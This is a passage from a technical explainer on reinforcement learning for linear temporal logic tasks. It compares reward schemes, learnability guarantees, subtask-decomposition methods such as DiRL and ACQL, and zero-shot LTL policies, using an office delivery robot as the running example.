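| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

### Why no discounted reward is always right

The trouble with ordinary discounting arises even for F target, without any Büchi condition. In the four-state example from the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, a quick action succeeds half the time, and a slow one leads to a waiting state from which the agent moves to the target with probability ε at each step.

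If the agent earns 1 for every step at the target, the two actions are worth the same when ε = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. If ε is smaller, so that the average wait is more than 99 steps, the agent takes the action that fails half the time. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 0.001. For any particular ε, the designer can set γ high enough to prevent this choice, but no single γ works for every ε.

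Alur and colleagues prove that a better-designed reward would not help. Their counterexample is an environment with four states and two actions. For any discounted reward machine and discount factor the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest reward fail to maximize the probability of reaching the goal. This holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, and a similar proof covers tasks of the form "always stay safe".

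The proof uses the same choice between a quick action and a slow one. First suppose that the agent never leaves the waiting state and that the quick action always works. The reward must then favour the quick action by some margin. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t are together worth less than half that margin. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.0043 to a total of up to 100. Now let the agent leave the waiting state with a probability so small that it is almost certainly still there at step t. The slow action then succeeds with certainty in the long run, but its discounted reward has hardly changed. If the quick action fails once in a million attempts, it still earns more reward even though the slow action is the better choice.

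The theorem does not apply to the sink scheme or to eventual discounting, since the first changes the environment and the second does not discount unrewarded steps. Both avoid the problem of slow success, but the designer still has to guess a parameter whose safe range depends on the unknown probabilities.

### Average rewards

With an average reward, the agent maximises the mean reward per step over an endless run, so a wait of any finite length does not lower it. For F target, suppose a machine gives 1 at every step after the agent has reached the target. The average reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues use this to translate reachability and safety formulas exactly.

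Alur and colleagues also show that G F d is harder. Under a reward machine that reads only the labels, a robot that is certain to visit the desk once every million steps gets almost the same average reward as one that never visits, because their traces are almost the same. A robot that is always at the desk with probability 0.99, and otherwise never, gets a clearly higher average than the first robot, even though only the first is certain to satisfy the formula. Their paper leaves open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do better.

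Le and colleagues proved that it can, for every LTL formula and for the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, which covers everything that Büchi automata can express. The machine needs memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit does not affect a long-run average, so if the machine has no memory, a car that never visits the station receives the same average reward as one that visits once.

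Their construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The program searches the product for sets of states in which the agent can stay forever, with the automaton accepting again and again, by taking one prescribed action in each state. It selects enough of these sets to cover every state that belongs to one. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in a selected set. If the agent deviates from the prescribed action, the rewards stop for good. The reward doesn't depend on how often the automaton accepts, so patrols with two-step and ten-step rounds both earn 1 per step. The steady policy from the table would now average 1 and the risky one 0.5.

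If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine must also record every transition the agent has seen and recompute the sets whenever a new one appears. For an office of 108 squares with four actions and a two-state automaton, the product has at least 864 transitions, and the machine may need a separate state for each of the 2⁸⁶⁴ possible records. If the designer knows the possible transitions in advance, the machine needs barely more states than the automaton.

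To learn from such rewards, Le and colleagues solve a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k they use the discount factor 1 − 1/k, require a policy within 1/k of the best, and allow the learner to miss that target with probability at most 1/k². Because these probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, the learner almost surely fails only finitely often. From some round on, every policy it returns is optimal, but nobody can tell which round that is. This proves that agents can learn any LTL task in the limit, and it settles a second question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

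### What finite training can promise

A designer who has to stop training needs a stronger guarantee, and the standard one is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses an acceptable margin and a failure probability δ. A PAC algorithm comes with a number of training steps after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within that margin of the best one. This number may grow with the size of the environment and the required precision, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

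Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that only finitary formulas allow this. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any trace decide whether the formula is true. The formula "d and X d" is finitary with H = 2, but F d is not, because the robot could still visit the desk after any number of steps away from it. The parcel formula isn't finitary either. A finite run can prove that the robot has delivered the parcel, but the robot can also stay on a dry floor for any number of steps without delivering it, and during that time it has neither succeeded nor failed.

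The argument for F h, where h is a target state, uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state g with two actions. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the two actions swap roles. In both, either action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p. Repeating the right action succeeds with probability 1, but the agent has no evidence about which action is right until it first leaves g. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.

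The probability of seeing no exit in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ. An algorithm that may fail with probability at most δ therefore needs at least

N = log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number of steps an algorithm promises, some p makes it too small. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by building a suitable pair of environments for each. Alur and colleagues had independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm works for all safety formulas.

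A tiny change in a transition probability can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. Suppose one corridor is always dry and each trip through another carries a one-in-a-million risk of a splash. A robot that always uses the dry corridor satisfies G (not w) with probability 1, while one that always uses the other satisfies it with probability 0. A thousand training trips through the risky corridor would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the difference, and a simulator that left out the splash would never reveal it. The difference hardly matters over a working day of 1,000 trips, but the impossibility result is severe because "always" in the formula has no time limit.

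Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms. They combined five reward schemes, including the sink and Bozkurt's two discount factors, with three learning algorithms, and ran all 15 combinations on two tasks. One was the pair of actions above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 training steps. The other was a grid with cells that hold the agent in place and cells that trap it. For each setting they estimated the share of training runs that produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. With enough steps this share rose from 0 to 1, but the number of steps needed increased steeply as p fell. The other combinations and the grid gave similar results. Although only the theorem can rule out better algorithms, the experiments show that the problem already appears in very small environments and at quite ordinary probabilities.

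### Ways to get a guarantee

One remedy is to know more about the environment. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm must be given the possible transitions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead requires a time T, called the recurrence time. T must be long enough that, under any policy that depends only on the current product state, a run of T steps has a high probability of visiting at least twice every state that it would keep revisiting forever. Such a run is long enough to show the agent's long-term behavior.

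Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, the algorithm treats that action as leading straight to success, which gives the agent a reason to try it. Training stops once every action the current policy could take within T steps has been tried that often.

They tested it on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and stay out of a trap. The product had 12 states, and T was 19. With the settings they chose, their formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and the theory guarantees, with 90 per cent confidence, a policy within 0.3 of the best satisfaction probability. This guarantee is valid but very pessimistic, since every policy they observed was optimal and, in a second test, far fewer samples were usually enough.

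It becomes useless if the designer knows only the smallest positive transition probability. Perez and colleagues give a formula for calculating an upper limit for T from this probability. For their grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps, although the true value is 19. The number of tries grows with the square of T.

Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that, when time runs out, returns a policy and the best margin it can prove, though that margin may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

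Another remedy is to change what the formula means. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. If F target expires with probability 0.01 at each step, the agent has about 100 steps on average to reach the target. A slow action that succeeds with probability 0.001 per step has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding in time, so the agent should prefer the action that works half the time. Discounting leads to the same choice, but in GLTL the time limit is part of the specification, where a reader can see and question it. Discounted LTL, which Alur and others studied in 2023, also changes the formula's meaning. Perez and colleagues stress that both logics differ significantly from ordinary LTL. A designer who adopts either one should work out again which behaviours it favours.

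Restricting the tasks and environments can also help. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that learn in a single run, without being returned to a starting position. It requires a communicating environment, in which the robot can get from any state to any other, and a formula that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as G F d or F G d. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula is then either 0 or 1.

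The product with the automaton may not be communicating, because an LDBA that has entered "failed" never leaves it, even if the robot could easily drive back to the desk. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct reward machines that keep the whole product communicating, so that a standard average-reward version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments it did so reliably, including on tasks where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. This again guarantees only convergence and sets no limit on training time. The guarantee also excludes G (not w), since a single wet step violates that formula permanently.

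Their method can also pursue a second goal, which makes up for the fact that recurrence formulas don't limit the time between visits. A robot that visits the desk once a year satisfies G F d. The designer can ask for the policy with the highest average reward among those that satisfy the formula, and choose a reward that favours frequent visits.

### Choosing an approach

The designer should first ask whether the task is really endless. Most robots work in shifts, and a shift has a last step. If the robot makes one move per second for eight hours, H is 28,800, and any formula evaluated over exactly those steps is finitary. The fixed-horizon reward for finite tasks and its guarantees then apply. The patrol formula needs rewriting, because on a finite trace G F d only requires the robot to be at the desk at the last step. "Visit the desk at least once in every ten minutes" is closer to what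 most people mean by a patrol, and it also rules out a robot that visits only once a year.

A long horizon makes training harder. The training bound that Yang and colleagues derive for finitary formulas grows at least with the cube of the horizon H, and the agent's state has to include the time left and the time since the last visit. Training on ten-minute episodes that start from varied positions may be a workable substitute for training on whole shifts, provided the designer tests the policy on whole shifts.

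If a task has no sensible time limit, an LDBA with eventual discounting is a reasonable default. It ignores the time between accepting transitions, rewards each one immediately and has a single parameter. Since nobody knows the safe range of that parameter, the designer should train with several values, such as 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, and compare how often the resulting policies keep up the required behaviour in long test runs. If the policies rank differently at the two highest values, the parameter is probably still too low or training was too short. For a robot that nobody can reset, the average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues is the better choice, as long as the robot can recover from everything it might do.

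These methods give a useful finite-time guarantee for an endless task only if the designer can supply facts about the environment, such as a reliable recurrence time. If a safety case needs a failure rate, the designer has to get it by testing the finished policy over a stated period. If 300 independent test shifts all succeed, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails in fewer than one shift in 100 under the test conditions.

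## Splitting the formula into subtasks with their own policies

The methods described so far train one policy on one reward that covers the whole formula. The alternative is to split the task into short subtasks of the form "reach this, avoid that", train a policy for each, and have a planning program choose the order in which the robot runs them. The parcel task has two subtasks, reaching the parcel and then reaching the desk, each without touching the wet floor.

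Splitting the formula makes rewards much more frequent during training. In the earlier example, an untrained robot earned a reward in one episode out of 400. If each leg has its own reward, the robot earns the first in about one episode out of 20. Once it can reach the parcel reliably, training for the second leg can start there, and the robot again earns a reward in about one episode out of 20.

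*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) gives a simple procedure for automatically extracting subtasks from the automaton. For each automaton state, a program finds the outgoing transitions to states from which the automaton can never accept, such as "failed". The robot must avoid the conditions on these transitions and reach those on the state's other outgoing transitions. In the parcel automaton, "carrying" has a transition to "failed" for w without d and one to "done" for d, so the subtask is to reach the desk and stay dry on the way.

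### SPECTRL and abstract graphs

A designer can also write the task in a language made for such subtasks. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced one, SPECTRL, which has four constructions. In the table, b is a condition on a single state, and φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are specifications.

| Construction | A finite run satisfies it when |
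|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true in at least one state |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b is true in every state |
| φ₁; φ₂ | the run consists of a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of the two |

A longer run succeeds if some initial part of it satisfies the specification. The parcel task becomes

(achieve p; achieve d) ensuring dry,

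where "dry" is true whenever the robot is off the wet floor. This is almost the LTL formula, with two small differences. The robot must be dry at the step where it reaches the desk, and that step must come after the pickup, so a parcel that was already on the desk does not count as delivered. As before, the robot may cross the wet floor after delivery.

SPECTRL cannot express an endless patrol, because every SPECTRL task ends. It also has no "and" between tasks, so to let a robot fetch a parcel and the mail in either order, the designer has to write out both orders and join them with "or". With three items, the designer has to write out six orders.

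Jothimurugan and colleagues first used the language to produce a single reward. Their program built an automaton that also stored numbers, such as how close the robot had come to a target, and computed a graded reward from them. The resulting policies succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on every task they tested.

Their next method splits the task instead. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, translate a specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of the environment, and each edge for the subtask of getting from one region to the next by a safe route. The translation follows the four constructions:

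- "achieve b" gives a start vertex, a vertex for the region where b is true, and an edge between them.
- "ensuring b" keeps the graph and adds to every edge the requirement that b stays true.
- "φ₁; φ₂" connects the final vertices of the first graph to the vertices that come right after the start of the second.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" merges the two start vertices.

A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path through the graph from the start to a final vertex and respects the safety condition on every edge of that path. The graph has at most one more vertex than the specification has constructions, so it avoids the exponential growth of automata, although the specification may be long. The parcel task needs three vertices: start, parcel and desk. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) uses the same graphs to refine SPECTRL specifications automatically.

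### The DiRL algorithm

An abstract graph shows which routes the specification allows but not which ones the robot can complete. In an example by Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a nine-room building. It must visit the top-left or bottom-right corner, then go to the top right, avoiding an obstacle throughout. The obstacle is on the left, so the bottom-right corner looks like the better first stop, but walls block the direct path from there to the top right.

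Their algorithm, DiRL, trains policies and searches for a route at the same time:

1. Starting from the start vertex, train a policy for each outgoing edge with a standard RL algorithm. The basic reward is 1 if the robot reaches the next region safely and 0 otherwise.
2. Run each policy many times to estimate its success probability P, and give the edge the cost −log P.
3. Among the vertices not yet processed, pick the one with the cheapest path from the start.
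4. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along its path.
5. Otherwise, run the policies along that path, collect the states in which the robot arrives, and train a policy for each outgoing edge from those states. Then go back to step 2.

The success probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its edges. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL can therefore find it with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths in a graph.

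Suppose the four policies in the nine-room building would have these success probabilities.

| Subtask | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to top left | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Start to bottom right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Top left to top right | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Bottom right to top right | 0.50 | 0.69 |

DiRL first trains the two policies that begin at the start. The bottom-right corner has the lowest cost, 0.05, so DiRL next trains the policy from there to the top right, which gives that path a total cost of 0.74. The top-left corner has the next lowest cost, 0.22. DiRL trains the policy from there, which lowers the cost of reaching the top right to 0.33, and the search ends. The chosen path, through the top left, succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the path through the bottom right would have succeeded with probability 0.475. If the bottom-right policy had reached the top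 right 90 per cent of the time, that path would have had a total cost of 0.16, and DiRL would have stopped without training the fourth policy.

Step 5 matters because a policy may fail when it starts from states that were missing from its training. If the first policy always brings the robot to the parcel from the west at full speed, the robot may skid into the puddle under a second policy trained only from a standstill. Training the second policy from the states the first one actually reaches prevents this mismatch. This is easiest in a simulator that can resume from a stored state. With a physical robot, the designer can run the earlier policies first and start training the next one wherever they end.

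Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chained policies satisfy the specification with a probability of at least the product of the edge probabilities along the planned path. The true probability may be higher, because a run can leave that path and still succeed by another. The planned path may not be the best one, because Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, and here the weight of an edge depends on where the previous policy leaves the robot. DiRL also commits to one path for all runs, even if the robot would do better to go left from one side of a region and right from the other.

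### How well DiRL scales

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building, where the robot chooses a speed and a direction at each step. In each segment of a task, the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite room by way of one of the two other corners, without touching an obstacle. The five tasks ranged from half a segment to four segments, and the longest allowed 16 different routes. They compared DiRL with the original SPECTRL method, the reward-machine methods QRM and HRM, a TLTL robustness reward, and R-AVI, a hierarchical method that also plans over regions.

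In results averaged over ten training runs, DiRL quickly found good policies for all five tasks, while none of the baselines got beyond one segment. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. It also learned all five tasks when some of the doors were closed. In the nine-room building, most baselines managed the simple tasks but failed when an early choice affected a later stage.

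The second environment was a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a block, grasp it, lift it and bring it to a goal. The task had three versions, and in the last one the arm also had to choose between two pairs of goals. DiRL learned all three, though it learned the last more slowly, and the baselines were ineffective.

The comparison favours DiRL in one respect. DiRL can practise a late subtask directly from stored states, whereas an agent with a single policy has to get through all the earlier stages in every episode. This advantage is available in a simulator but would be smaller on a physical robot.

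### One policy per subgoal

DiRL trains a policy for each edge, so two edges that lead to the same room have separate policies. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one policy for each subgoal, such as "go to the desk", and uses it at every stage that needs it. An option is a policy with a stopping rule, and here each option stops when it reaches its subgoal.

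The framework sorts propositions into three kinds: subgoals, things to avoid, and events outside the agent's control, such as a phone call that cancels an errand. After training the options, a planner computes the value of starting option o from position s when the automaton is in state u. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, this is

Q(u, s, o) = R(s, o) + V(u′, s′),

where R(s, o) is the total reward along the way, s′ is the place where the option ends and u′ is the automaton's next state. V(u′, s′) is the value of the best option from there. Since movement costs something, R is negative, and the planner looks for the cheapest complete sequence of options.

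The separation pays off when the task changes. The planner needs only 10 to 50 more rounds of calculation for a new formula with the same subgoals, and the robot needs no further practice. Learning the original policies took tens of thousands of steps. (Other methods train a single policy that takes the formula itself as an input.)

Araki and colleagues tested the framework on a delivery grid, a two-jointed arm that had to touch coloured balls, and a simulated arm that packed food into a lunchbox. The tasks included sequences, choices and errands that might be cancelled. The options learned much faster than a reward machine, partly because each option was rewarded for reaching its own subgoal. A greedy planner that picked whichever next subgoal was easiest to reach learned just as quickly but found worse routes on tasks that involved a choice.

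Under certain conditions, the framework guarantees that the robot reaches its goals, but not that it obeys the safety rules. Each safety violation incurs a finite penalty, whereas the penalty for never finishing is unlimited. So if the mop is in the middle of the puddle, the best policy is to drive through the puddle and fetch it. Araki and colleagues point out that ending the episode at the first violation puts safety ahead of finishing. The designer has to choose between these priorities, because the formula "stay dry and fetch the mop" doesn't specify which requirement to give up when the robot can't meet both.

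### Automaton constrained Q-learning

Manganaris and colleagues argue that separate policies become impractical when the things to avoid change from stage to stage, because each combination of goal and safety rule may need its own policy. Their method, automaton constrained Q-learning (ACQL), instead trains one policy that takes the current subgoals and the automaton's state as inputs.

A technique called hindsight experience replay makes the rewards less rare. If the robot was heading for the desk but ended up by the window, the program also stores the run as though the window had been the goal, so the robot still learns how to reach the window.

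A second network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, where a negative margin means that the robot will break a rule. At each step the policy takes the action with the highest expected reward among those with a positive estimate. The limit on the margin is always zero, so the designer doesn't have to choose an acceptable total penalty for each task, as they would with ordinary penalties.

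The experiments used three simulated robots: a point that moves on a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The baselines were logical options and a reward-shaped version of CRM, the reward-machine method with counterfactual updates. Each method trained for five million steps, except logical options, which trained for five million steps per option. The researchers repeated the training five times. The table gives the percentage of successful test runs for the point, quadcopter and ant, in that order.

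| Task | ACQL | Logical options | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal, then another | 84, 100, 99 | 99, 99, 91 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 99, 93, 99 | 100, 93, 76 | 61, 0, 3 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach the second | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Patrol between two goals and always avoid a region | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

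Logical options did about as well as ACQL when there was nothing to avoid, and better for the point robot on the first task. The large differences were in the other three tasks, where logical options received a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step, the value used in the framework's own code. This penalty failed, though a different one might have worked. For the patrol task, a run counted as a success if the robot safely completed one round within 1,000 steps, a much weaker requirement than patrolling forever.

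ACQL is not fully reliable either. The 60 per cent for the point robot is an average over five training runs, three of which always succeeded and two of which never did, so a designer should train several policies and test each one. Both of ACQL's new components were necessary. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four tasks fell from 92 to 13 per cent. With an ordinary sum of penalties in place of the smallest margin, success on the tasks with a region to avoid was about 5 per cent.

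Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a six-jointed arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet, in order, without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then on a real arm. The simulation matched the cabinet's geometry exactly, so the test gives little evidence of how well the policy would work if the model were inaccurate.

ACQL works only for formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes F G d. Manganaris and colleagues also mention that ACQL's estimates do not fully account for what the task requires after the current subgoals. This is a general problem with splitting a task.

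### When the quickest first leg is the wrong one

Suppose the office holds two parcels, and the robot can bring either one to the desk. Parcel A is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the desk. Parcel B is 4 steps from the robot and 3 from the desk. A policy that learns only to reach a parcel in the fewest steps goes to A, so the whole task takes 12 steps instead of the 7 it would take with B.

Each policy is optimal for its own subtask. The first reaches a parcel as fast as possible, and the second takes the shortest route from there to the desk. More training makes the robot more certain to choose parcel A. The planner cannot correct this, because the graph for the parcel task has one vertex for "at a parcel" and only one path through it.

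The loss also affects the probability of satisfying the formula. If every step has a 1 per cent risk of skidding into a puddle, the route through A succeeds with probability 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 and the route through B with probability 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93. A policy trained for the safest first leg picks A, because that leg succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the leg to B succeeds 96 per cent of the time.

The designer can fix this case by defining two propositions, a for parcel A and b for parcel B, and writing "achieve a or achieve b" for the first leg. The graph then has a vertex for each parcel. Logical options would compare 2 + 10 steps with 4 + 3 and choose B. DiRL would also choose B, by comparing success probabilities of 0.89 and 0.93. If no step carried any risk, however, both routes would have a success probability of 1, and DiRL would not favor the shorter one.

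This works because there are only two ways to finish the first leg. Araki and colleagues prove that chained options are as good as the best policy for the whole task if, among other conditions, each subgoal is true in exactly one state. The robot then always starts the next leg from the same state, however it got there. A robot arm cannot meet this condition, because its subgoals are regions that it can enter from any direction and at any speed. In their experiments with arms, the reward machine needed about ten times as many training steps as the options but eventually earned a higher return. Araki and colleagues suggest that the arm had learned to swing through one target towards the next. The simulated cheetah, by contrast, ran into each turning point at full speed and overshot because its policy for one leg took no account of the next.

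A policy is hierarchically optimal if it is the best that the available subtasks allow. In the parcel example, the 12-step route is hierarchically optimal if "reach a parcel quickly" is the only first subtask available.

### Training the first leg with the second in view

The remedy is to judge the first leg by what it makes possible afterwards. LPOPL, the algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues built on progression, keeps a separate value estimate for each remaining formula but links them. When the robot picks up a parcel, the remaining formula changes from the whole task to "stay dry until you reach the desk". LPOPL then makes the usual Q-learning update to the estimate for the whole task, but takes the value of the next state from the estimate for the new formula. The pickup itself earns a reward of 0 because the task is not yet complete, so all of its value comes from the second leg.

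With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on delivery, the two parcels compare as follows.

| | Parcel A | Parcel B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start if the pickup itself earns 1 | 0.9¹ = 0.90 | 0.9³ = 0.73 |
| Value of the second leg just after the pickup | 0.9⁹ = 0.39 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Value at the start if only delivery earns 1 | 0.9² × 0.39 = 0.31 | 0.9⁴ × 0.81 = 0.53 |

A separate subtask policy is based on the first row, where A is better, while LPOPL learns the values in the last row, where B is better. Off-policy learning makes this practical, because the robot can improve its estimates for the second leg while it is still looking for a parcel. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are stored in tables, LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task it is learning.

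*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* applies the same principle to continuous movement. Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) give each automaton state its own actor network, which chooses actions, and critic network, which estimates future reward. When an action changes the automaton's state, the critic for the old state learns from the critic for the new one. Unlike LPOPL, the method uses each step to train only the networks for the current automaton state.

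Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that moved over satellite images. In a canyon, the rover had to visit one type of site and then a riskier one without entering unsafe ground. After 10,000 training episodes it succeeded from 98.8 per cent of landing positions, compared with 21.4 per cent for a single pair of networks. On a longer route along the rim of a crater, with 13 pairs of networks, it succeeded in all 200 test runs. The researchers had also tried giving a single pair the automaton's state as an input, either as a number or as a code with one digit per state. Both versions did poorly, which they attributed to the order that such codes impose on the states. That is plausible for the numbers but not for the other code, which has no order, so it remains unclear why separate networks did better.

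Looking ahead requires LPOPL to learn more. It needed a network for each of the 27 formulas that the fixed-order Minecraft tasks produced, while a hierarchical method needed only 8 policies, one for each event. When the order was partly free, LPOPL needed 34 networks, and the hierarchical method needed 8 policies and 10 controllers to choose between them. LPOPL still improved about as fast as the hierarchical method at first. It also did best when Toro Icarte and colleagues made the tasks much harder by requiring the agent to be in a shelter at night. For formulas that produce too many networks to update at every step, they suggest running the updates in parallel or updating only a random selection each time.

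The policies are also harder to reuse. An option for "go to parcel B" is useful whatever comes next, but LPOPL's policy for the first leg is learned with the later delivery to the desk in account. If the parcels must go to the charger instead, the robot has to learn the first leg again.

A guarantee of optimality in the limit also doesn't help an agent that never converges in practice. QRM links its estimates in the same way as LPOPL, yet in the 16-room building it failed on every task longer than one segment, while DiRL, which has no such guarantee, learned them all. A designer should therefore split a task with many stages and use separate propositions wherever the choice of parcel, door or route affects a later leg. For a short task like the parcel delivery, linked estimates are practical, and the robot can learn for itself that the farther parcel is better.

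## Policies that accept new formulas after training

Most of the methods described so far require new training for each new formula. Another group of methods trains a single policy on many randomly generated tasks, with the task given as an input. After training, the designer can give the agent a formula that did not appear in training, and the agent can act on it without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot generalisation.

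With these policies, the designer has to finish the formula before the robot sets off, not before training begins. If the office robot should fetch the mail today instead of the parcel, only the formula changes. Mistakes in the formula also take less time to fix. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, trained such a policy in about three hours on one graphics card, and correcting a formula afterwards requires no retraining.

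The policy is usually trained to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula, averaged over a distribution of formulas. It can do well on this average and badly on the formula the designer needs if training included no similar formulas. The methods differ mainly in how they describe the task to the policy, because a good description presents a new formula as a task the policy has already been trained on.

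### Five ways to describe a task

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) uses progression to give the policy whatever remains of the formula after each step. A graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input, converts the formula's syntax tree into a vector, a list of numbers. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean.

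The other four methods start from an automaton, which already encodes what the formula's operators require. RAD-embeddings pretrains a graph network to compress any finite automaton into a vector, which the policy takes as input. GCRL-LTL trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time and uses a graph search over the Büchi automaton to pick the order. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) write in *DeepLTL* that this search ignores the things to avoid, which GCRL-LTL considers only once the robot is moving. Their method, DeepLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence of things to reach and avoid, whereas GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues, gives it only the current step.

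| Method | What the policy receives | Later steps included | Endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the remaining formula, as a graph | yes | no |
| RAD-embeddings | a vector for the automaton | yes | no |
| GCRL-LTL | the next proposition to reach | no | yes |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of sets to reach and avoid | yes | yes |
| GenZ-LTL | the current set to reach and avoid | no | yes |

### One formula in DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL

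Both papers test a simulated robot among randomly placed coloured regions, two of each colour by default. One of the formulas is

(not (magenta or yellow)) U (blue and F green).

The robot must reach blue without touching magenta or yellow, and then reach green by any route. The automaton has the states "blue next", "green next", "done" and "failed".

DeepLTL handles the formula in four steps:

1. A program searches the automaton for every path that leads to acceptance. Here there is only one.
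2. It writes the path as a sequence of pairs: reach blue and avoid magenta and yellow, then reach green and avoid nothing.
3. One network encodes each set, and a second reads the pairs from last to first and produces a vector. The current pair comes at the end because it matters most for the next action.
4. The policy combines this vector with the sensor readings and chooses actions until the robot enters a blue region. The automaton then moves to "green next", and the sequence shrinks to its second pair.

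When a formula allows several paths, the program uses the learned value function to estimate how well the policy would do on each, then picks the best. Because the sequence includes green from the start, the policy can head for whichever blue region is closer to a green one.

During training, DeepLTL samples random sequences rather than formulas, starting with short ones. It gives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a region the robot should avoid. It discounts every step, so the policy may accept a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula in order to finish sooner. Jackermeier and Abate chose this deliberately and note that eventual discounting would work too.

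GenZ-LTL uses the same automaton but passes on only the first pair. The robot has a separate distance scan for each colour. The program labels the blue scan "reach" and merges the magenta and yellow scans into a single "avoid" scan by keeping the shorter distance in each direction. If magenta is 3 metres away and yellow is 1.5 metres away in the same direction, the merged scan reads 1.5 metres. The program leaves out the green scan until the robot has reached blue. Green then becomes the "reach" scan, and the "avoid" scan is empty.

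The policy therefore needs only the skill of reaching one kind of region while avoiding another. Without the merging, the code for a subgoal needs one entry for each proposition and one for each possible combination of propositions, which is 4 + 2⁴ = 20 entries for four colours and 10 + 2¹⁰ = 1,034 for ten.

GenZ-LTL also treats the "avoid" part as a hard constraint, much as automaton constrained Q-learning does, and sets a time limit for each subgoal. For the formula (not yellow) U ((blue and green) or magenta), the robot may look for a place where blue and green overlap. If no such place exists, the program sends the robot to magenta when the time limit expires. The earlier methods have no such limit, and their agents often got stuck.

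### What the policy loses by not looking ahead

A policy that receives only the current subgoal can choose the nearer parcel even when choosing the other would shorten the whole delivery. Separately trained subtask policies have the same problem. Jackermeier and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the agent enters a room to complete the first step and the door locks behind it, making the second step impossible. Guo and colleagues accept that their method can report failure on a formula that the robot could have satisfied.

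In their tests on four shorter formulas in the coloured regions, DeepLTL's successful runs took 220 steps on average and GenZ-LTL's took 255, but GenZ-LTL succeeded 99 per cent of the time and DeepLTL 91 per cent. On four longer formulas, GenZ-LTL both succeeded more often (98 per cent against 87 per cent) and took fewer steps (409 against 505). Looking ahead saved DeepLTL time on sequences like those in training, but not on longer ones.

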